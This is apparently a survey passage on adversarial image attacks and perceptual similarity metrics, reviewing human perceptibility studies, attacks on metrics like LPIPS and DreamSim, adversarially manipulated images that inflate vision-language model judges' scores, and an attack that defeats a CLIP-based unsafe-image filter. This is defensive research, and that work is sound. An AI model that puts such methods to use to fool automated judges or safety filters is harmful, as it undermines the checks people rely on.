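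In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), Sen, Zhu and colleagues tested how much an image must change before people notice. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change step by step until they noticed it. They could step back to the original at any time. The ten kinds of change ranged from altering one pixel's red value to altering all 268,203 colour values in the picture, and two came from standard adversarial attacks. Of the 68 people recruited, the researchers kept the 42 who passed all four attention checks. In each check, the image suddenly became very noisy at step 20, and the participant had to stop within two steps of that point.

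The design makes it possible to test every norm at once. Eight of the changes move each affected colour value by the same amount $a$. If $s$ values change, then for any $p$ above zero

$$\|\delta\|_p=a\,s^{1/p}$$

Two changes with the same $a$ that affect the same number of values therefore have the same norm for every $p$. If any of these norms described human vision, people would notice both changes at the same $a$.

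People noticed some changes sooner than others even when the same number of values changed. In the cat picture, they noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at a median of 62 steps, but a change to 288 red values around the eyes at 37. In the panda picture, the median was 57.5 for 288 scattered red values and 31 for 96 scattered pixels changed in all three colours, which is also 288 values. If the norms matched human judgement, a change to more values would be easier to see. But people noticed a change to a central square of the panda picture at a median of 6 steps and a change to the whole picture only at 9.5. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white animal.

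Changes that people find equally noticeable can have very different L1 distances. In the panda picture, the median L1 distance at which people noticed a change was 8,928 for the 96 scattered pixels and 1,068,581 for one of the adversarial attacks, about 120 times as much. An L1 limit high enough to allow the attack when it is barely visible would also allow any change to the scattered pixels.

SSIM, earth mover's distance and distances between the embeddings of a recognition network failed the same kind of test. Earth mover's distance measures how much work it takes to turn one image's distribution of pixel values into the other's. The 3-norm varied least at the point where people noticed a change, though it still varied a lot. Its advantage depends partly on how the researchers rescaled the metrics to make them comparable, and the study used only three photographs.

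Few designers of attacks had checked how closely their metrics follow human judgement. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that these norms match perception, half followed other papers in using them, and the rest gave no reason.

### LPIPS and the visibility of attacks

The best evidence for a metric comes from *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which proposed using LPIPS to define which attacks a classifier should withstand. Laidlaw and colleagues repeated Zhang and colleagues' same-or-different test with photographs and attacked versions of them, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, an average of five per pair. Perceptibility is the share of answers that were "different". Participants also called 4.1% of identical pairs different,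 so an invisible change would have a perceptibility of about 4%.

The study covered seven attacks at three strengths. Two of them, PPGD and LPA, search for the most damaging change within a limit on LPIPS. The researchers generated each attacked image against a classifier trained to resist that attack.

| Attack and limits | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity: 2, 4, 8 (out of 255) | 7% | 11% | 39% |
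| L2: 600, 1,200, 2,400 (values from 0 to 255) | 8% | 12% | 51% |
| Changes to JPEG coefficients | 6% | 16% | 51% |
| Small displacements of pixels | 8% | 17% | 37% |
| Recolouring | 14% | 42% | 75% |
| PPGD, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7% | 9% | 25% |
| LPA, LPIPS: 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14% | 27% | 45% |

At the familiar limit of 8/255, people noticed the change to these photographs 39% of the time, even though they saw each image for only a second.

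Laidlaw and colleagues then computed the average LPIPS distance for each attack and strength and compared it with perceptibility. The correlation was 0.94 with LPIPS based on AlexNet. A ResNet-50 network did almost as well, and even a network with random weights did better than L2.

Each data point in that correlation is an attack at one strength, so there are 21 points, not 2,800. Suppose three attacks have average LPIPS distances of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and viewers notice them 10%, 30% and 50% of the time (invented figures). The correlation is perfect, but within each attack, the images where people noticed the attack might have the same distances as the images where they missed it. An evaluator who applies a threshold to single images needs distances that differ between these two groups, and the 0.94 doesn't show that they do. Part of the correlation must also come from testing each attack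 at three strengths, because a stronger version of the same attack is both further from the original and easier to see.

The table shows that a limit on LPIPS controls visibility only loosely. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed the PPGD attack 9% of the time and the LPA attack 27%. Some of this gap may arise because an attack doesn't have to use all the distance the limit allows. Laidlaw and colleagues describe limits with the same label as similar in perceptibility, but the rate at which people noticed attacks at the "medium" limits ranged from 9% to 42%.

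Their numbers also need converting before reuse. Their distance omits the learned weights and takes the square root of the sum, so 0.5 on their scale corresponds to 0.25 in the unweighted version of the LPIPS formula given earlier.

### SCOOTER

Some attacks recolour a picture or rework it with a generative model, without any norm bound, and their designers present the results as imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested six such attacks with 346 participants and found that none of them was imperceptible.

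Participants saw one image at a time, without the original, and rated it from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 attacked ones. The researchers hand-picked the photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and removed any with watermarks, filters or other signs of editing.

Before starting, participants had to read five colour-blindness test images correctly and spot the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The rating itself included six attention checks, three with crudely distorted images and three with a written instruction to choose a certain answer, and anyone who failed two was excluded. In the first experiment, 128 people accepted the invitation. The colour test removed 17, the pairs 16 and the attention checks 5, and another 16 dropped out for other reasons, which left 74. Everyone had already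 declared that they were not colour-blind, and the researchers think some failed the colour test through inattention.

The analysis had to show that two sets of ratings are alike, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. A study with too few participants would find no significant difference between real and attacked images even if the attack were obvious. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Let $\Delta$ be the average rating of real images minus that of attacked ones. The test starts from the assumption that the two differ by more than a set margin, here 0.2 points, and splits it into two claims:

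$$\Delta<-0.2\qquad\text{or}\qquad\Delta>0.2$$

An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data reject both hypotheses. The margin comes from the ratings of real photographs. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants for each of the first three attacks, and the groups' average ratings of real photographs differed from the overall average by up to about 0.2. A statistical model accounted for participants rating different images.

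| Attack | How it changes the image | Classifier fooled | Attacked images | Real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | generative model | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | generative model | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | shifts all hues | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | generative model | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | recolours regions | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
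| NCF | recolours regions | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

Even the smallest gap is more than five times the margin. Failing an equivalence test does not by itself prove that the gap exceeds the margin, but the p-value for the claim that $\Delta$ exceeds 0.2 was 1.000 for every attack, so a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant. A seventh attack, designed to fool classifiers without access to them, also failed the equivalence test, with a gap of 1.01.

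Participants in the AdvPP experiment also doubted the real photographs, which averaged only 0.59. They took about 24 minutes in total, compared with 18 or 19 in the first four experiments.

How robust the classifier appears depends on which changes an evaluator accepts. NCF fooled it on 92% of the photographs, so an evaluator who accepts any recolouring would report a robust accuracy of 8%. But an average rating of −1.69 means that at least 84% of the ratings were on the "modified" side, so an evaluator who accepts only changes that people overlook would reject most of those images.

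The attacks may have been easier to spot than usual. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the target classifier, which was trained to resist small changes, forced the attacks into more obvious edits than those in the original papers. The participants also knew they were looking for edits and had just practised finding them, unlike someone scrolling past a picture online.

### Automatic ratings of the same attacks

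Running the study costs about £215 per attack, so Fazlija and colleagues checked whether software could replace the participants. They combined eight automatic measures into one score, giving each attack points for its rank on each measure. Most of the eight compare whole collections of images, as FID does. They also correlated 15 full-reference metrics with the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ, a neural network that rates an image's quality by comparing it with the original, was the most consistent. Finally, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, much the same instructions as the participants.

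| Attack, least visible first | Combined score (higher is better) | Attacked images (rounded) | TOPIQ's correlation with people, per image | Attacked images GPT-4o flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 17 | 240 | 0.10 | 29% |
| ACA | 11 | 1,270 | 0.14 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 21 | 420 | 0.46 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 21 | 1,340 | 0.27 | 89% |
| cAdv | 19 | 910 | −0.06 | 90% |
| NCF | 31 | 2,730 | 0.13 | 95% |

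The combined score ranks NCF far ahead of the other attacks, though people found it the most obvious, and places AdvPP and ACA last. Fazlija and colleagues call this ranking almost the direct opposite of people's. That is a little strong, since the rank correlation is about −0.75 when the attacks are ordered by the gap in ratings and −0.55 when they are ordered by the ratings of attacked images alone.

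The size of the image sets may explain part of the reversal. The researchers used every successful image, and FID-type distances tend to be higher for small sets. NCF had the most images and the lowest distance, 147, and AdvPP had the fewest images and the highest distance, 1,865. An attack that rarely succeeds therefore tends to score worse on this measure, regardless of how its images look.

The per-image correlations avoid that problem but are still weak. TOPIQ did best on four of the six attacks. PieAPP, another learned metric, did best on cAdv, with a correlation of 0.17, and PSNR did best on NCF, with 0.15. LPIPS, one of the 15 metrics, didn't come first for any attack. SSIM had the lowest correlation of any metric on SemAdv, at 0.07.

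Noise in the human ratings lowers some of these figures. For NCF, 61 participants rated 1,839 images, which gave fewer than two ratings per image, and even a perfect metric could not closely match such unstable averages. But AdvPP's 241 images received about ten ratings each, and the best correlation was only 0.10.

GPT-4o can rate a full set of 2,966 images for less than $5, and it rated 96% of the real photographs as real. Excluding ACA, which people spotted about as easily as SemAdv, it also flagged around nine in ten images from the four attacks that people found easiest to see. It flagged only 29% of the images from AdvPP, the attack that came closest to fooling people. Its average rating for AdvPP was 0.50, on the "real" side, whereas people's was −0.52. Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a rough first check. An attack that it flags is probably visible, but people still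 need to check any attack that it passes.

### Why the studies disagree

Correlations of 0.94 and near zero can both be right, because the researchers asked people different questions and compared the answers with different things.

| Study | Could people see the original? | Question | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues | no | What does it show? | labels from separate groups |
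| Sen and colleagues | yes, by stepping back | When do you notice a change? | distances at the point of noticing |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | yes, about a second apart | Same or different? | averages for each attack and strength |
| Fazlija and colleagues | no | Real or modified? | averages for each attack, and single images |

Whether people notice a change can depend on whether they have seen the original. ACA produces what is in effect a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original, so anybody who saw both would notice. But when shown alone, its images drew less suspicion than those from DiffAttack, which mainly alters edges in the background. A full-reference metric compares an image with its original, so it can't measure whether the image looks natural by itself. It would therefore still disagree with some of SCOOTER's ratings even if it perfectly predicted whether people would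 call two images the same or different. The safeguard determines whether it matters more that an image looks natural or that it matches the original. Someone who sees a doctored photograph online rarely has the original, whereas a buyer can compare a stolen image with the seller's preview.

Averages are also easier to predict than single images. Fazlija and colleagues didn't report an average LPIPS distance for each attack, so their results don't contradict the 0.94. They did report average TOPIQ scores, which were almost the same for AdvPP (0.36), the least visible of the six attacks, and NCF (0.35), the most visible.

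The changes to the images also differed. Laidlaw and colleagues set limits that produced everything from nearly invisible noise to obvious recolouring, so the metric had a wide range to rank. In SCOOTER, most attacked images were plainly modified, and when nearly every rating is close to −2, there is little variation to predict. TOPIQ did moderately well only on SemAdv, an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture at once, so the attacked images differ mainly in how far the colours moved. The other attacks leave local flaws such as unnatural patches, smoothed textures and garbled lettering, which can reveal that an image was modified while barely affecting an average over all its pixels.

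Sen and colleagues' negative result for neural networks seems harder to reconcile with Laidlaw and colleagues' positive one. Part of the explanation is that Sen and colleagues used only the last hidden layer, whereas LPIPS compares several layers position by position. They also measured distances with the same network that the adversarial attacks had targeted. Such attacks change the network's activations a lot while changing the image little visibly. For the macaw picture, the median distance at which people noticed a change was 13.6 for one of the attacks but only 1.8 for scattered changes to red values. Laidlaw and colleagues tested only attacks, so their study could not have revealed such a gap between attacks and ordinary noise.

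## What happens when an attack is optimised against the metric?

An evaluator can use a similarity metric either to describe an attack's result or to limit the attack. In the first case, the attack runs under some other limit, such as a maximum change of 8/255 to any pixel, and the evaluator computes SSIM or LPIPS afterwards. The score then doesn't affect which change the attack finds. In the second case, the attack may use any $x'$ with $d(x,x')\le\varepsilon$, so a change that the metric doesn't detect uses up none of the allowed distance $\varepsilon$.

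For instance, SSIM computed on brightness ignores hue. This hardly matters when measuring the effects of ordinary compression or noise, but an attack under a limit on SSIM could recolour the whole picture without changing the score.

The attacker doesn't need to know about such a blind spot in advance. Suppose a metric disagrees with people on one in 1,000 randomly drawn changes (an invented figure). A search through 5,000 independent candidates then has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error. If the metric is a neural network, its gradient shows which pixel changes move the score fastest, so the search can be much shorter. The metric's agreement with people on ordinary images therefore overstates its agreement on attacked ones.

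A safeguard looks more robust than it is if the metric assigns a large distance to images that look alike, because the evaluation then excludes changes it should allow. It looks less robust than it is if the metric assigns a small distance to images that look different, because images that no longer show the same content then count as successful attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence on the second kind of error, because their LPA attack searches under a limit on LPIPS distance. The attack applies no penalty for distance within the limit and a growing one beyond it. At a limit of 0.5, people noticed the result 27% of the time, so LPIPS did not fail completely as a constraint. But LPA was designed to fool a classifier, and a search for the most visible change within the LPIPS limit might find changes that people notice much more often.

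### Overturned similarity judgements

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested the first kind of error on 12,227 BAPPS triplets in which all the human raters had picked the same image as closer to the reference. They altered the image that the metric rated closer and counted how often the metric switched to the other one. One attack could change every pixel by just under 4/255, and another could change only one pixel out of 4,096.

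The table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of all triplets on which each metric agreed with people both before and after the attack. WaDIQaM-FR is a neural network that rates image quality.

| Metric | No attack | Small changes to many pixels | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 80% | 61% | 45% |
| SSIM | 81% | 38% | 66% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83% | 0.1% | 58% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92% | 20% | 17% |
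| LPIPS (VGG) | 90% | 11% | 31% |
| DISTS | 91% | 72% | 31% |

LPIPS based on AlexNet matches human judgements best on unattacked images but does worse than plain L2 under either attack. DISTS withstands small changes spread over the patch but not a change to one pixel. Ghildyal and Liu checked by eye that the changes were imperceptible, but did not run a viewer study. A single altered pixel may well be visible as a dot, but it is unlikely to change which image people judge to be closer.

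Attacks on one metric also affect others. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 images that fooled LPIPS by shifting pixels slightly, then tested the same images on 18 other metrics and variants. The images overturned between 2% and 31% of correct judgements, depending on the metric. With further pixel changes, again aimed only at LPIPS, the range rose to between 10% and 43%.

DreamSim agrees with people better than older metrics do on the triplets used to develop it, but its agreement falls further under attack. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) altered only the reference image in each triplet. DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of triplets before the attack, on 46.3% when the change had an L2 norm of at most 0.5, and on 0.9% when the limit was 2.0. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly shifts each colour value by about a third of one step on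 the 0 to 255 scale. In a second test, on 500 photographs, changes with an L2 norm of at most 1.0 raised the typical DreamSim distance between a photograph and its altered copy from 0 to about 0.6. Ordinary pairs of images that far apart showed different things.

### Newer metrics and the MSU leaderboard

*BiRQA* (Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2026) tested the opposite error, in which an attack raises the score of a damaged image. The tests used photographs whose quality people had rated, and allowed changes of up to 8/255. The strongest attack on each metric reduced its rank correlation with these ratings from 0.89 to 0.24 for LPIPS and from 0.94 to 0.27 for TOPIQ, which is newer and more accurate but was hardly more robust.

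Moscow State University's *Metrics Robustness Benchmark* (2023) publicly ranks metrics on this weakness. The university released it on 7 June 2023 and added 23 metrics on 14 September 2024, including the first full-reference ones. It now covers more than 40 image and video metrics and nine attacks. The leaderboard reports five scores, averaged over the attacks. Absolute and relative gain measure how far an attack raises a metric's score. Energy distance and the Wasserstein score measure how far the whole distribution of scores moves. The robustness score is higher for metrics whose scores change less.

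In the paper behind the ranking, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2024), Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues tested 15 metrics and found that their resistance to attack varied widely, with some highly resistant. Resistance alone doesn't make a metric useful, since one that gave every image the same score would rank first. The benchmark also uses SSIM to measure how much the attacks altered the images, but Ghildyal and Liu's results show that small changes can distort SSIM scores too.

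### Vision-language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use a model that reads both images and text for scoring. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, manipulated images and asked such models how well each matched its description. Every model they tested gave the manipulated images inflated scores. The models were similarly unreliable when comparing two images side by side, and changing the instructions did not remove the problem.

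*On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) compared random noise with optimised changes. Two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 750 generated images from 0 to 100 under six scoring procedures. Random noise moved each average by less than one point. The strongest optimised change, limited to 8/255, raised all twelve averages, by 9 to 14 points for Qwen and by 0.7 to 36 for LLaVA. An evaluator who tested these judges only with noise would have called them stable. Both models are small, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones.

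The choice of judge affects the result even when the judge isn't attacked. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) counts an attack on a vision-language model as successful if a judge's score for whether two captions mean the same passes 0.5. Over 36,000 pairs, the scores of two judges, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra, had a correlation of 0.937, but GPT-6.1 Terra's were 0.116 higher on average. The new technique raised the average score equally under both judges. It raised the success rate less under GPT-6.1 Terra, because most pairs had already passed 0.5 without the technique.

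### R-LPIPS and adversarial training

One repair is adversarial training, which fits the metric on attacked images. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) refitted the weights of LPIPS on BAPPS while an attack altered one of the two images being compared. On unattacked images, average agreement with people across the six kinds of distortion in BAPPS barely fell, from 69.8% to 69.2%. It fell most on traditional distortions such as blur and noise, from 74.6% to 70.9%. When an attack could change one image by up to 8/255, average agreement was 59.9% for LPIPS and 62.4% for R-LPIPS.

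That is a small gain, and the attack was probably weak. Ghildyal and Liu overturned 78% of LPIPS's correct judgements on the same dataset with changes less than half as large, even though they used only triplets with a clear winner. As with classifiers, a metric's measured robustness is an upper bound that a better attack can lower.

The R-LPIPS paper also reports that nearly all photographs altered by at most 0.05 per pixel get an LPIPS above 0.5, while R-LPIPS stays low. It counts this as a success for R-LPIPS on the grounds that the changes are nearly invisible. But 0.05 is about 13/255, and participants in a study by Laidlaw and colleagues noticed smaller changes, of 8/255, 39% of the time. The high LPIPS scores may overstate a difference that some people could see.

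Replacing the metric also changes what a threshold permits. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' hardened classifiers kept 26.6% accuracy under an attack with LPIPS limited to 0.5. When Ghazanfari and colleagues limited R-LPIPS to 0.5, accuracy fell to 4.3%, and they concluded that the defence breaks easily. However, R-LPIPS gives lower scores to the same small changes, so a limit of 0.5 lets the attacker make larger ones. Their examples look unaltered, but without a study of viewers, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from a better metric and how much from a looser limit.

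Gushchin and colleagues identify a difficulty with training metrics in this way. An attack on a cat photograph does not change its correct label, but it may slightly lower the photograph's quality, so the original human rating no longer quite fits. Their method leaves some images in each training batch unattacked and trains the metric to rank the attacked images correctly relative to those. For their own metric, BiRQA, this raised the lowest correlation under any of four attacks from 0.30 to 0.60, while the correlation on unattacked images fell from 0.95 to 0.94.

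### LipSim and certified limits

LipSim limits how fast the score can change. Its designers trained a network to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, but built each layer so that the output never moves further than the input did. A network $f$ with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. LipSim also scales every embedding to length 1 and takes 1 minus the cosine as the distance $d$. If an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an image $x$, its distance from any other image $y$ satisfies

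$$|d(x+\delta,y)-d(x,y)|=|\langle f(x+\delta)-f(x),f(y)\rangle|\le\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

The first inequality holds because $f(y)$ has length 1, and the second because $f$ is 1-Lipschitz. So a change with an L2 norm of 0.1 can move the score by at most 0.1, whatever attack produced it.

For a triplet in which LipSim places $x_1$ closer to the reference $x$ than $x_0$, the same reasoning gives a radius within which no change to the reference can reverse the choice:

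$$R=\frac{d(x,x_0)-d(x,x_1)}{\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2}$$

If the distances are 0.40 and 0.25 and the two embeddings are 0.5 apart, the radius is 0.15/0.5, or 0.3.

Without an attack, LipSim agrees with people on fewer triplets than DreamSim does, 85.6% against 96.2%, but it still agreed with them on 72.2% under an attack with an L2 limit of 2.0. The proofs for the same version guarantee much less, a correct choice on 63% of triplets at an L2 limit of 0.14 and on 11% at 0.42. A version trained for wider margins raises the 11% to 23%, but agrees with people on only 82.9% of unattacked triplets.

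The guarantee depends on a norm, and choosing that norm again means deciding which pictures count as the same. Adding 8 to every pixel of a 256 by 256 greyscale picture produces a change with an L2 of 8.0, about 19 times the largest of those radii. The cosine distance cannot exceed 2, so the general bound adds no information for any change with an L2 above 2, which includes most shifts and rotations. The bound also applies to changes that matter. Erasing a small, faint object produces a small L2 change, so LipSim cannot assign it a large distance, even if the object was the picture's main subject.

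### The repairs re-tested

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked the reference images of DreamSim's test triplets, applying the same attack limits to every metric. They also built a metric from CLIP by training its image network on attacked images and then fine-tuning it on human choices. The table shows each metric's agreement with people, using the most robust versions of LipSim and the CLIP metric.

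| Metric | No attack | L-infinity of 4/255 | L2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 84.5% |

A metric can therefore be made robust without losing much agreement with people. Before the fine-tuning on human choices, the robust CLIP networks agreed with people more often than the ordinary ones. Croce and colleagues suspect that the robust training suppresses features that carry no meaning. But on BAPPS, where the differences are in low-level appearance, the same robust metric fell from 74.7% to 29.2% under the L-infinity attack. R-LPIPS fell to 7.0% there, far below the figures in its own paper, although the two tests differ in scoring and in which image they attack.

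These weaknesses matter most when the metric is itself the safeguard. Croce and colleagues built a filter that gives each picture the label of its closest match in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of unsafe pictures, but only 4.2% after an attack changed them by up to 8/255. With a robust CLIP, it caught 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after. The attack was again limited by a norm bound, and the test doesn't cover cropping or recolouring.

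### When the attacked model supplies the metric

LPIPS uses a network's activations to measure the distance between images, and that network can be the classifier under attack. Laidlaw and colleagues call such an attack self-bounded, and one that uses a separate network externally bounded. The same self-bounded limit, such as 0.5, permits different changes for different classifiers. If a classifier's activations shift a lot after any slight change to an image, most changes exceed the limit, and the classifier may pass a test it would fail if another network measured the distance. In their evaluations, Laidlaw and colleagues used AlexNet to measure distance for attacks on every classifier. AlexNet had matched people's judgments best.

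The choice of metric also arises in training. One classifier of small photographs was trained to resist attacks using distances from its own activations, which change as it learns, and another using distances from AlexNet. Under the two attacks limited by AlexNet distances, the AlexNet-trained classifier had accuracies of 26.6% and 9.8%, compared with 13.1% and 2.1% for the other. Its lead was smaller on four other attacks that didn't use LPIPS. It withstood all four on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.9%. Some of the larger lead may come from using the same metric in training and testing. On larger photographs, each classifier did better under one of the two AlexNet-limited attacks.

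### Scoring an attack by its own objective

Suppose one attack minimises LPIPS and ends at 0.05, while another minimises L2 and ends at an LPIPS of 0.15. The first attack's lower score mainly shows that its optimisation worked. A table of LPIPS scores would therefore rank it as harder to see even if viewers noticed it more often. Comparing the attacks by L2 would favour the second for the same reason.

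Training image-processing software against a metric causes the same problem. Gushchin and colleagues cite earlier work in which training software to improve its score on a vulnerable metric made the pictures worse or added visible flaws. MSU's *Image- and video-quality metrics analysis* also lists lower visual quality as a consequence of training against a metric. A metric that the attack did not use is a better check, but a related one may share the same errors. Ghildyal and Liu demonstrated this by transferring attack images from LPIPS to other metrics.

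## Why are attackers modelled with norm bounds, and is that realistic?

Attackers can't exploit a norm bound the way they can exploit a learned metric. If the limit is 8/255, a change of 20/255 exceeds it, however carefully the attacker optimises the change. But real attackers may have no reason to stay within such a limit. Norm bounds were first used to study neural networks, and only later to model attackers.

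### How 8/255 became the standard

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to test an assumption. A tiny change to a picture does not normally change what it shows, so a network that recognises objects well should keep its answer. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that made the classifier $f$ give that label:

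$$\min_r\|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Here $m$ is the number of pixel values. An approximate search succeeded on every image tried. For AlexNet, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps out of 255. In a test on digits, the network still chose the right label 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable to people, but changes about a sixteenth as large, computed for the network, brought its accuracy to zero. The experiment set no threshold for the size of the change, because that size was what it measured.

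In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fixed the maximum change to any one input value and measured the resulting errors. They reasoned that an 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so a classifier shouldn't respond to changes smaller than that.

The L-infinity norm also suited their explanation of why the attacks work, which is that many small changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. A linear classifier multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If every value moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output, and the weights have an average size of $m$, the output rises by $\epsilon mn$. With 3,072 colour values, weights of size 0.01 (an invented figure) and a change of 8/255, the output rises by 0.96, while changes with random signs would typically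 move it by about 0.02.

The argument from precision justifies only a very small bound, though. Goodfellow and colleagues used a bound of 0.007 for an ImageNet photograph but 0.25 for handwritten digits. They justified the larger bound by arguing that each pixel of a digit is basically ink or no ink and that people can still read the result.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier to do well on the worst change within a norm bound. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and chose the L-infinity norm because earlier work had treated it as a natural choice. They also called for more comprehensive notions of similarity. For CIFAR-10 they set the limit at 8 steps, without explaining why in the main text. Their classifier labelled 87.3% of untouched images correctly and 45.8% under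 the strongest attack they tried.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking when there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. It took its thresholds from that literature: 8/255 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 for ImageNet and, under the L2 norm, 0.5 for CIFAR-10. The thresholds were meant to ensure that no permitted change altered the correct label. None of these papers derives 8/255 from measurements of human vision. It seems to be a convention that persisted because each new defence had to be comparable with the previous ones, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still tests at 8/255.

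One early complaint was that this bound is too large. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that the benchmark's attacks at 8/255 alter images so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. But those attacks weren't designed to evade a detector. Gilmer and colleagues recount that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors with attacks that took the detectors into account.

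### What a fixed bound makes possible

RobustBench tests all classifiers on the same list with the same images, the same bound and AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. Each attack runs only on the images where the previous attacks failed. The table gives some entries from the CIFAR-10 list at 8/255. The top entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

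| Classifier | Untouched images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ClusTR, a defence from 2020 | 91.0% | 0.0% |
| A classifier trained for provable robustness | 44.7% | 32.6% |

Without a common test, people might still think ClusTR is an effective defence. RobustBench also records when somebody finds a better attack. MeanSparse scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, but a further attack reduced that to 73.1%, and RobustBench now ranks it second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack score and still calls MeanSparse the most robust.

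A fixed bound also shows how slow progress is. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images to raise the record by three percentage points. They predict that the record will level off near 90% with further scaling, partly because some changes within the bound make the original label wrong. Bunzel took 98 hardened classifiers from this list in 2026, and none was newer than 2024.

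Searching for the worst change is also comparatively simple under a norm bound. The attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If a step leaves the permitted set, the attack moves to the nearest permitted image, which under an L-infinity bound only requires clipping each value. LPIPS has no similarly simple rule for finding that image. Mądry and colleagues started this search from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final errors were similar, with no outliers. This suggests that the search gets close to the worst case but doesn't prove it, and finding the exact worst case is computationally intractable in general.

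Failures under a norm bound also matter when attackers have more freedom. Someone who may crop, recolour or redraw an image may also change it by 8/255. Robustness can't be higher over a larger set of changes that includes the norm-bounded ones, so an attacker who knows the leading classifier and has this extra freedom can fool it on at least 26% of these images. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore call robustness to small changes "necessary but not sufficient". The failures would be worth studying even without attackers. Goodfellow and colleagues took them as evidence that a network with excellent test scores had not learned the concepts behind the labels.

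### Randomised smoothing

Attacks can show that a classifier fails, but they can't prove that it is robust. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that tests on known cases guarantee nothing about untried changes, and that many defences failed once somebody improved the search for attacks. Certified robustness is a proof that no input within a stated distance of the original changes the output, so the distance must be defined in a way that makes such a proof possible.

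The best-known method for large images is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee. It turns any classifier into a new one. To label an image, the method makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, and has the original classifier label each copy. The most common label is the answer. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability $p>1/2$, no change with an L2 norm below

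$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$, for example, is 1.28.

To see why, picture the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Changing the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud by $r$. The move does the most damage if the boundary of the region with the right label is flat and at right angles to it. Along that direction the cloud is an ordinary bell curve, so the share of copies with the right label falls from $p$ to

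$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma\big)$$

The top label keeps more than half the votes, and so wins, as long as $r<R$. With $\sigma=0.25$, the radius $R$ is 0.32 for $p=0.9$ and 0.58 for $p=0.99$. A variant that also uses the probability of the runner-up label gives a radius at least as large.

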